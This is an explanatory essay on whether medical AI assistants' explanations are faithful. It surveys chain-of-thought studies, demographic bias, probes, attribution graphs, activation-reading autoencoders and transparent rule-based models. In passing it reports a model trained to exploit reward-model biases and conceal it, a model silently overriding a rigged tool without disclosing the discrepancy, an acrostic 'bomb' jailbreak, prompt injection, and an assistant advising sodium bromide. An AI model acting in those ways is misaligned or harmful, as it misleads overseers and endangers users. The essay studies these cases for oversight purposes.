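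*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether the medical terms that models cited in their explanations drove their answers. Only 19.2% of the symptoms and 31.8% of the anatomical terms did. The paper recommends treating such explanations as hypotheses about a model's reasoning, which seems right because they should be tested before anyone acts on them.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a more dramatic figure in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, but it is harder to interpret. They made small clinical changes to exam questions, such as replacing "mild" with "severe" or changing the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of cases across 14 models, most of them small, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change. But if a change has no effect on the answer, reasoning that doesn't mention it may still be faithful. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible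 in 98.5% of the edited questions they checked.

When Xu and colleagues changed a question about acute mountain sickness to chronic mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning still discussed the acute form. They also found that corrupting the chain of thought left accuracy unchanged, and that the models did no worse when they wrote no reasoning. The written reasoning was apparently unnecessary for these models on these exam questions.

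### Changing the patient's sex or race

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same description of a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, varying only the stated age and sex. The table shows how often the models sent 25-year-olds to an emergency room, out of 30 attempts for each sex.

| Model | Men | Women |
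|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 6.7% |

The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that is more common in women of childbearing age, and to recommend a doctor's appointment. For men, they were more likely to suggest a tumour or other mass. This difference between the sexes disappeared at age 65. Wong argues that both possibilities need urgent attention, because idiopathic intracranial hypertension can cause permanent loss of sight.

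Wong tested only one set of symptoms, and measured the models' recommendations and diagnoses rather than whether their reasoning mentioned sex. But the case shows how hard such an influence would be to spot. An explanation that went from symptoms to diagnosis to appointment could be accurate about every step it described and still not tell a woman that the same model would have sent a man with her symptoms to hospital.

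*Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers* describes an explanation from a consumer product, Docus AI, that contradicted the product's own figures. Docus AI assessed a male and a female version of a possible heart attack without chest pressure, and for each it explained why the symptoms fitted a patient of that sex. It gave the woman a lower probability, even though her symptoms matched a pattern that doctors associate more with women. It also called immediate medical attention "crucial" for the man, but prompt evaluation only "important" for the woman.

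A model's stated reasoning sometimes reveals that demographics influenced its answer. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about medical images without attaching any. When the prompt described a 32-year-old Black woman asking about her chest X-ray, Claude diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and wrote in its reasoning that the diagnosis was "based on demographics and classic pattern". This explanation is more useful than one about shadows on the lungs, because it gives the reader a clear reason to reject the diagnosis. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* reports a similar result for DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning cited links between diseases and demographic groups when it invented example patients.

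Even an open reference to demographics may not reveal what prompted it. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed a thyroid condition. With a line about diversity and inclusion added to the prompt, it brought up demographic groups and gave a wrong diagnosis instead. If a developer put such a line in a health app's hidden instructions, the patient would see the remarks about demographics but not the line that led to them.

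Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably remove these influences. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five models more than 9,000 emergency cases based on hospital records, each in a male and a female version with different first names. The urgency score changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Step-by-step reasoning increased this rate in four of the five models and made all five agree less with human triage. Removing the name, age and sex from the input worked much better for one of the models, Gemini-3-Flash, reducing its rate from 11.7% to 0.5%. In radiology, however, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* suggests that step-by-step reasoning may reduce bias.

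### Asking an assistant what would change its answer

A user who distrusts the answer to "Why did you say that?" could instead ask, "What would have to be different for you to say something else?" Someone can test the reply, which is close to the type of explanation that the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions. It asked each model for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified different answer correct, then had the model answer the changed question. In a successful example, MedGemma 27B raised a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, and the correct dose of heparin, a blood thinner, rose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In a failed one, GPT-4o mini proposed changing a patient with bowel disease from a man to a woman, but its answer stayed the same.

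Only 25.3% of 900 attempts succeeded. MedGemma did best, at 63.3%, but it had answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly, so a model can answer a question correctly and still fail to identify what would change that answer. The test is somewhat harder than the user's question, because the model had to reach one particular answer and some replies failed only because of their format. Even so, running the assistant again on a changed input is safer than asking it to predict the result.

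### Why incomplete reasoning can still be useful

Korbak and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defend reasoning text against some of these criticisms. They argue that the text is informative, even if incomplete, when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may have to write out the intermediate results of a long calculation in order to use them.

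Lanham and colleagues' results broadly support this. The model depended most on its reasoning for algebra problems, where its accuracy without reasoning was only 28%, and least for easy science questions. Logic problems are a partial exception because the reasoning influenced the answers but hardly improved them.

Reasoning text can also be useful without being faithful. If it contains the wrong dose limit, a pharmacist can correct the mistake whether or not it affected the answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, step-by-step explanations appeared to help physicians judge when a model was right. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) separates the link between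 the computation and the text from the link between the text and whoever checks it, and treats each as having its own limits.

This defence is convincing for complicated tasks, such as adjusting several drugs for a patient with poor kidney function. It is much less convincing for the influences in the previous experiments, because a father's opinion, a patient's sex and the assistant's own earlier answer are simple cues that a model can act on without writing about them. Reading the reasoning is therefore a better way to catch a faulty calculation than to catch a bias.

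The range of tasks that require written reasoning may also shrink. Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied, and today's models can add up ten paracetamol tablets without writing out the calculation. Some developers are experimenting with models that reason in hidden states instead of words, as REALGUARD does. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a proposal by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to track how changes in model design affect monitorability.

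### When the patient sees only a summary

Some assistants show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. This gives a patient another reason to doubt the account, because the summary can leave out something the full text included.

Young's experiment suggests how much users could miss if they see only a model's final answer. Young used a keyword search to find mentions of the planted hint in the models' reasoning and in their answers. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers.

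| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful reasoning of the 12 models according to Young's main test, but someone who read only its answers would almost never have learned about the hint. These figures are only indirect evidence about summaries, because the models were answering exam questions and nobody had asked them to report what influenced them. A keyword can also appear in a text that denies using the hint. A summary could do better if its writer, human or machine, were told to include what influenced the model.

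A company therefore can't use tests of the full reasoning to support claims about a summary. It should plant hints and check whether they appear in the text that patients read. It should also keep the full reasoning for auditors, who might find the father's opinion there when the summary mentions only stomach ulcers and kidney disease.

Problems can also arise when software passes on only part of a reply. In some of Vohra's tests, the model wrote in its prose that there was no image but still named a disease in the separate diagnosis field. A patient who read the prose would have been warned, but a hospital system that imported only the diagnosis would have recorded a disease without any evidence.

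Without seeing the assistant's reasoning, the ibuprofen user can check whether the father's opinion affected the answer by asking the same question in a new conversation and not mentioning him. A different answer would suggest that his opinion mattered. One attempt proves little, since assistants can give different answers to identical questions, but the user should speak to a pharmacist if the two answers conflict.

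### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can try to train assistants to give more faithful accounts. Examples to train on are hard to find because human experts don't know what caused a model's answer, and the causes may change as training changes the model.

To make explanations more faithful, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on one-word explanations built to fit the models' own predictions. For models with 13 billion parameters, faithfulness scores rose by 0.115, 0.094 and 0.292 for three styles of explanation. Training the models only to give correct answers often raised the scores by less than 0.01 or lowered them.

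*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compared two ways of training models to report what had influenced their decisions. Models trained to imitate examples could identify the influential factors but were poor at mentioning them when asked to explain a decision. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, taught models to do both. The correlation between what drove their decisions and what they reported reached 0.664 at best, where 1 would be perfect. This is an improvement, but explanations can still omit a factor that influenced the decision or cite one that made no difference.

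Developers can also change how a model works through a question. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had models split a question into smaller ones and answer those first. When the researchers corrupted these written steps, the final answer changed much more often than when they corrupted an ordinary chain of thought, so the models were relying on the steps more. For the ibuprofen question, the smaller questions might be whether the user has an ulcer, takes other medicines or has already had ibuprofen today, though the father's opinion could still influence the answer to any of them.

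A model might explain itself better than an outsider could, because it has access to its own internal computation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests this idea of "privileged access". If the idea is right, training an assistant to explain itself should work better than REALGUARD's approach of training a separate model to explain it.

Explanations also have to stay accurate when a developer updates the assistant. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain how they had behaved at an earlier stage, while keeping their behaviour close to what it was then. The behaviour still drifted a little, and the explanations described the new behaviour more faithfully than the old behaviour the models had been trained to explain. This suggests that the models had learned something about themselves and were not just repeating their training examples. But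 their explanations could still be wrong, and training can also make wrong explanations more persuasive, as in the Qwen experiments described earlier.

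## Explanations read from the model's internals

If the father's opinion changed the assistant's advice about ibuprofen, it must have changed the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, even if the model never mentioned the opinion. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of activations, often thousands long, for every token. Each layer computes its lists from the previous layer's, and the last layer's lists determine which token the model is likely to write next.

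Anyone who runs the model can record its activations, but readers can't interpret the raw numbers. A probe checks the activations for one chosen property, a sparse autoencoder splits them into features that people can name, and an attribution graph traces how those features led to an output. Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words.

### Probes as cheap guardrails

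A linear probe is a very small classifier that reads activations. To build one for the health app, a developer would collect conversations labelled safe or harmful, record the assistant's activations on each, and train the probe to predict the label:

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Suppose there were only three activations, 1.5, 0.5 and 1, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and b was −1.5. The sum would be 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.5, and σ turns this into a probability of 0.82.

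Probes add little computation because the assistant has to compute its activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters. A probe can also check an answer while the assistant is writing it. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, presents free software that lets a probe stop an answer before the next token appears.

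Anthropic uses a probe to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a guard model. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the guard model, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than their guard models did, which could be a problem for clinicians and biologists.

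Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them. A health app whose conversations go back months would have to test for the same problem.

If a probe blocks the paracetamol message, the app can truthfully report that the score exceeded the threshold. But the score is a sum of thousands of small products, none of which has a name. The developer could show the user where in the message the score jumped, but this might be misleading, because the activations at each token also contain information about earlier tokens. For example, if the score jumped at "bed", the probe might be responding to the total dose.

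### Information that a model has but does not use

Researchers also use probes to find out what a model has represented internally. If a probe can detect from the activations that a patient needs emergency care, the activations must contain that information, but the assistant may not have used it.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports such a gap in clinical triage. The model's internal representations distinguished the cases almost perfectly, but methods that intervened on them could not correct its errors. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found something similar for hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes up. Probes could detect them, but changing the activations accordingly did not correct them in any of the seven models tested. In all but the smallest models, the model's confidence in its output was at least as good a warning sign as the probe.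 The paper still identifies a narrow use for probes in medical question answering, where a company may want to block an answer before the first word appears.

An explanation based only on a probe can therefore fail in the same way as a plausible rationale. "The assistant recognised an emergency" could be an accurate description of the activations even if that recognition had no effect on the advice.

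### Splitting activations into features

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one usually contributes to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list of activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. *Glyph* (2026), which applies the method to clinical data, uses 8,192 features and two steps:

- features = TopK(h × W₁ + b₁)
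- reconstruction = features × W₂ + b₂

TopK keeps the K highest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original activations. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent a single concept. For the paracetamol message, the active features might include "medicine dose", "asking permission" and "bedtime".

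After training, a person or another model names each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and noting what they have in common, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. The name is a guess, which researchers can test by using it to predict which inputs will activate the feature. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders on medical text and found a feature it named "Taste Sensations", which scored 0.94 out of 1 on such a test. *MedSAE* (2025) used a medical language model to name features in software for chest X-rays, but warns that medical experts still need to check whether the features are clinically relevant and safe to use.

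Even an accurate name for a feature may be too broad. A feature called "overdose" might be active for suicide notes, poisoning guidelines and questions about vitamin C. A user told that it caused a block would probably assume their message was blocked as a suicide note.

Features can help explain refusals. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* examined requests that a small Google model answered but came close to refusing. For a question about running a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, the researchers found an "infectious disease" feature that could trigger a refusal. Knowing this would be useful to a hospital laboratory whose ordinary questions kept getting blocked.

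Named features do not necessarily make better detectors than plain probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained both kinds of detector. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the field, the features seemed to have an advantage when researchers combined them across several tokens, but this advantage shrank when the plain probes could combine information across tokens too. The survey cautions that results vary with the choice of features, classifiers and baselines. A company that only wants to detect dangerous messages may therefore gain little from a sparse autoencoder, which is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

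### Tracing a diagnosis

A list of active features does not show which of them affected the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, address this with attribution graphs, which connect features to each other and to the output. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, in five steps:

1. They trained a replacement model, which imitates the original but uses 30 million features in place of some of its internal parts.
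2. They ran a prompt through both models and added a correction wherever the replacement's activations differed from the original's.
3. They calculated how strongly each feature influenced later features and the next word, and removed the weak connections.
4. They grouped related features by hand and named the groups.
5. They suppressed a group in the original model to see whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

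In a medical example, the prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The researchers asked the model to name one other symptom to ask the patient about, and it answered "visual disturbances".

The graph begins with features for the pregnancy, the symptoms and the test results. These activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy, although the prompt did not contain the word. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. Features for an alternative diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disorders, were also active. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the condition, including the model's two most likely answers, visual problems and protein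 in the urine.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features and left the prompt unchanged. The features for related signs became much weaker or inactive. The model's output changed to a suggestion to ask about decreased appetite, with the explanation that the patient might have an inflamed gallbladder. This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on an internal diagnosis of preeclampsia, which a heat map of the prompt could not have shown.

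In a second, less clear example, the patient was a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and wrote that its presence would raise suspicion of an acute heart problem. But his listed symptoms gave only weak input to the model's features for acute heart problems. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses, as a doctor reading its explanation might assume.

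In another case, the graph contradicted the model's own account. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. The graph showed one group of features estimating the total while another worked out the last digit. An assistant that adds up paracetamol doses could likewise get the right total but describe a calculation it did not perform.

### Tracing a refusal

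Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude refused because mixing them produces a toxic gas, although it would advertise either one alone. The researchers traced the graph back from the word "I", since Claude usually began refusals with "I apologize".

The words "bleach" and "ammonia" activated features for the dangers of mixing them. Those features activated features for harmful requests, then features for refusing, and finally the word "I". Other features, which detected that a human was talking to an assistant, also promoted the refusal. The researchers then suppressed three groups of features, one at a time.

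| Features suppressed | What Claude wrote |
|---|---|
| None | A refusal |
| The dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | Something closer to a public safety announcement |
| A human talking to an assistant | An immediate warning not to mix the two |

These results support the fairly specific explanation that Claude linked the combination to a known danger, treated the request as harmful and refused. The explanation covers the process as well as the input, and the researchers could test its predictions.

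The last two rows also suggest that Claude had the information it needed to warn the user, but the graph indicates that the refusal features normally suppressed the warning. The researchers suspect that safety training caused this. Someone about to clean a bathroom with both products needs the warning more than an apology, so a developer who found this in a health assistant would have good reason to change the training.

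### Where attribution graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these show only a small part of what the model did. A company could not promise this kind of explanation to every user it refused.

A graph also describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original model through different computations. Researchers can check for this by suppressing features in the original model, but in some experiments they had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get a clear effect. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining what produced them.

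Graphs are also worse at explaining why something did not happen. In one test, a user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words, and Claude started to give instructions before it refused. The graph did not show why the refusal features did not activate sooner, so the researchers had to compare it with other graphs, form a hypothesis and test it separately. This matters because auditors are often most interested in the dangerous messages that got through.

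Interpreting a graph also takes too long to help the paracetamol user, who wants to know what to do before bed. Someone with training usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it.

### Describing activations in words

Researchers have tried to speed up this work by training language models to read activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether a hidden instruction is influencing it. The training used about a million examples with known answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it took only the equivalent of 10 hours on one high-end chip.

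An oracle can, however, give an answer that has little to do with the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists made-up and vague answers among the main problems. It adds that oracles are hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots, which fail to report a concept that is present in the activations. An auditor who asked an oracle whether the patient's race had affected the model's answer therefore could not safely rely on a "no".

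Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a method that doesn't need known answers. One model, the verbaliser, turns activations into a short text. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activations from that text alone. The researchers train both to reduce the error and report this score:

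score = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Their models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A text can score well and still contain false statements. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the test only checks whether the text contains enough to regenerate the activations. A text that describes the paracetamol message as a question about too much aspirin might score well, because most of it is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true.

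The researchers therefore also checked the descriptions in other ways. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbits in the description with a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn this edit into a change in the activations, and applied that change to Claude. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This shows that the description captured something that influenced the output, but not that every sentence in it did.

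In another case, the researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this. If a health app's assistant did the same with a dose calculator, its answer would look as if it came from the calculator when it did not.

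The method is still changing quickly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims and tested whether descriptions could reveal that a hint had misled a model. Every test result improved early in training, but some worsened with long training, so a developer can't assume that more training will make the descriptions more useful to auditors.

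### Who could use these methods now

Patients whose assistant has a probe already benefit from it, but only as a guardrail. None of these methods could yet explain a block to the paracetamol user reliably and within seconds. A description in words would be the easiest to read but also the riskiest, because the user could not tell which of its claims were false.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that the preeclampsia case does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. Research on medical models has more modest aims. *PSF-Med* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, to study why its answers sometimes change when someone rewords the question. *CRAFT* (2026) adjusts the internal parts that make a medical image model commit to an answer too readily, so that the model can decline instead. Its thresholds would still need validation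 at each hospital that used it. Both approaches could make a product safer without explaining its answers to doctors.

Auditors have the most to gain from readings of a model's internals, because they can spend hours on one case and treat each reading as a lead to check. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders this way before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the autoencoders' descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

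Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the software that scores its answers, and to hide this. One supposed bias was against recommending that users see a doctor. An AI agent investigated the model with different sets of tools. With natural language autoencoders, it could identify the underlying cause of the model's behavior even without the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them. When the agent could search only the early training data, which contained documents describing the biases, searching worked well and the autoencoders added nothing.

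A health company that uses another company's assistant usually can't run these methods itself, so it would have to rely on the provider's own audits. It could run them if it built its app on a model with publicly available weights, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released natural language autoencoders for several such models.

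## Rules and cited sources: parts that can be explained exactly

Explaining a fixed rule doesn't require interpreting activations, because a programmer wrote the rule. The explanation is faithful if it states the rule and the numbers the code used.

### How the dose rule produces its explanation

In the version of the paracetamol app that uses a dose rule, the software works through four steps.

| Step | With the paracetamol message | What does the work |
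|---|---|---|
| Extract the facts | Eight tablets taken, two planned, 500 mg each, all within 24 hours | Usually a language model |
| Add up the dose | (8 + 2) × 500 mg = 5,000 mg | Ordinary code |
| Compare it with the limit | 5,000 mg is more than 4,000 mg | Ordinary code |
| Redirect the user | Withhold the assistant's answer and show the NHS 111 message | Ordinary code |

The code can save the numbers from these steps and insert them into the explanation, so it describes the calculation that actually ran and no second model has to work out the reason afterwards.

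The company loses this guarantee if its staff write the explanation separately. Suppose a programmer lowers the limit for users who weigh less than 50 kg, but the message still mentions 4,000 mg. The app would then give some users a false reason, even though no machine learning is involved. The message should therefore take its figure from the same place in the code as the comparison.

A faithful explanation can also report a bad rule. If someone typed 40,000 instead of 4,000 in the rule, the app would let dangerous questions through and its log would correctly record why. But the mistake would be easy to find, because the log would show the wrong number.

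### Where a language model reads the dose

The first step, reading the user's message, is different because nobody can write down the rule the language model follows. The model handles phrasing such as "I've had two lots of four since breakfast" or "my daughter's taken eight" better than a list of patterns would. But if it reads "eight" as six, the code calculates 4,000 mg, which is not above the limit, and lets the message through. The log would then describe the arithmetic faithfully but be wrong about what the user wrote.

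The developer could investigate the misreading with methods from earlier sections, such as changing one word or scoring the words with SHAP. An easier solution is to show the user what the model extracted: "You have taken eight 500 mg tablets in the last 24 hours and want to take two more. Is that right?" Most people can correct a wrong number more easily than they can interpret a heat map, and once the user has confirmed the facts, how the model arrived at them matters much less.

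Confirmation doesn't help with facts that nobody mentioned, such as a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) suggests that language models struggle with this kind of context. The system it tested recognised every patient who had a medication problem, but identified all the problems and the right interventions in only 46.9% of patients. It failed mainly because it reasoned poorly about the patient's context, for instance by applying a standard guideline without adjusting it, and less often because it lacked knowledge of medicines. The system worked from patient records, which usually contain more context than a chat message.

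### Emergency rules that run before the model

Hinge Health, a US digital health company, uses ordinary code for decisions that it believes must never go wrong. In the talk *Guardrails First*, Agrawal (2026), the company's head of AI, describes a layer of code that runs on every message before the language model does. If a user mentions self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an acute medical emergency, the code directs them to an emergency number and the model never receives the message. Code also checks the user's identity and routes high-stakes questions, so that a clinical question doesn't end up with technical support.

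Agrawal avoids relying on written instructions for redirecting emergency messages because a user's message can override them, which is known as prompt injection. Code outside the model does not have this weakness. The company can also explain the redirection exactly: the code marked the message as an emergency, and it sends all such messages to the emergency number.

Agrawal does not explain how the code recognises an emergency or report how many emergencies it misses. If it searches for phrases such as "chest pain", it will miss someone who writes that an elephant is sitting on their chest, and may redirect someone who asks about a grandfather's heart attack. If it uses a classifier, we can still explain exactly how a marked message is routed, but not the more important decision to mark it. Making the software deterministic doesn't solve this, since a neural network can return the same output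 for the same message every time without anyone knowing why.

Rules also miss dangers that nobody anticipated. Agrawal describes a man who asked an AI assistant how to cut down on salt and was told to use sodium bromide. After three months he was in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. An emergency rule would have let his question through because it was not an emergency. A rule for checking answers would have caught the advice only if someone had listed sodium bromide.

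To find such failures, Hinge Health has automated judges score live conversations and has people read samples, including every high-stakes case. But an emergency that the code missed might not count as high-stakes, and the company would then depend on a judge or a random sample to find it. The judges also make mistakes. In one of Agrawal's examples, a judge marked correct advice about caffeine as a hallucination because it mentioned pregnancy. ZenML's *Building Guardrails for Member-Facing Healthcare AI* (2026) points out that the talk gives little guidance on which decisions need fixed code.

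### Rudin's case for transparent models

A model learned from data can be as readable as a rule. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build such models for high-stakes uses instead of adding explanations to models that nobody understands.

The argument's first premise is that a separate explanation can't match a complicated model everywhere. If it did, the developer could throw away the model and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because an explanation can predict a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. For example, a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record might never use race, but because race is correlated with both,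 an explanation based on race could predict its outputs well.

Rudin also rejects the assumption that transparent models must be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
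2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules by searching for the list that minimises:

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ. At 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

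Models with fewer inputs are also less likely to be given wrong data. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of answers, more than half of all surveys with 130 factors will contain an error. At the same rate, a dose rule with four inputs would have at least one wrong input in about 4% of cases.

Additive models are more flexible than rule lists. They give each input its own curve and add up the results:

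score = b + f₁(total dose) + f₂(body weight) + f₃(hours since the last dose)

Suppose an app blocks any message that scores above zero, and one message gets −4 + 3.1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.5. The app can truthfully report that the dose contributed 3.1, because the model computes the score with this exact sum. LIME produces a similar sum, but its formula only approximates the model. Sánchez likewise distinguishes post-hoc explanations from additive models, which reflect how the system actually works. The main limitation is that separate curves for dose and body weight cannot represent a dose that is dangerous only at a low body weight. The developer has to add a term for the two together, and a model with many such terms is no longer easy to read.

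A concept bottleneck model is designed for inputs like text and images. One part scores concepts that people have chosen, such as "the user is an adult", "the planned dose is too high" and "the user is in distress". A second, simpler part makes the decision from those scores alone. A reviewer who thinks the distress score is wrong can correct it and see whether the model still blocks the request.

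### Two replies to Rudin

Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from data that already has meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests; a chat message has none. A transparent model could count words, but it would treat "I have taken eight, not six" and "I have taken six, not eight" as the same message. To do better, the developer needs a language model to extract the facts, which moves the part nobody can explain to an earlier step. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in accuracy on images, but argues that developers can still build some transparency into such models.

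This reply limits the argument more than it refutes it. Guardrails need a language model to understand messages, but they don't need one to decide how to respond to 5,000 mg. If a rule makes that decision, an auditor can at least see where the uncertainty is.

Scores in a concept bottleneck can contain more than their names suggest. Because each score is a number rather than a yes or no, the model can learn to encode extra information in it. It might learn to output 0.14 for distress when a message mentions bedtime and 0.10 when it doesn't, if this helps the second part of the model, which combines the scores, predict the right label. The app would then report that distress contributed to the block, and the sum would be correct, but part of the real reason would be the mention of bedtime. Researchers call this leakage. Rounding each score to yes or no reduces it but usually makes the model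 less accurate. An auditor can also look for leakage by changing words that have nothing to do with distress and checking whether the distress score changes.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should bar companies from using a black box if an equally accurate transparent model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate a transparent model would be. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act contains such a rule. Rudin also complained that the GDPR did not make clear whether explanations had to be accurate. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment has since partly settled that question.

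### Sources that support an answer and sources that caused it

When an assistant writes the answer itself, a company can't explain the answer with a rule, but it can point to a source. Suppose the assistant says that adults should take no more than 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours and cites an NHS leaflet that the app retrieved. If the leaflet gives that limit, it supports the answer, but it didn't cause the answer if the assistant got the limit from its training.

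*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation must also point to a document that the model retrieved and that had a causal effect on the statement. The paper uses the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model finds its answer first and a source afterwards. Readers can't detect this by checking the source, because the answer and citation look the same whether or not the model used it.

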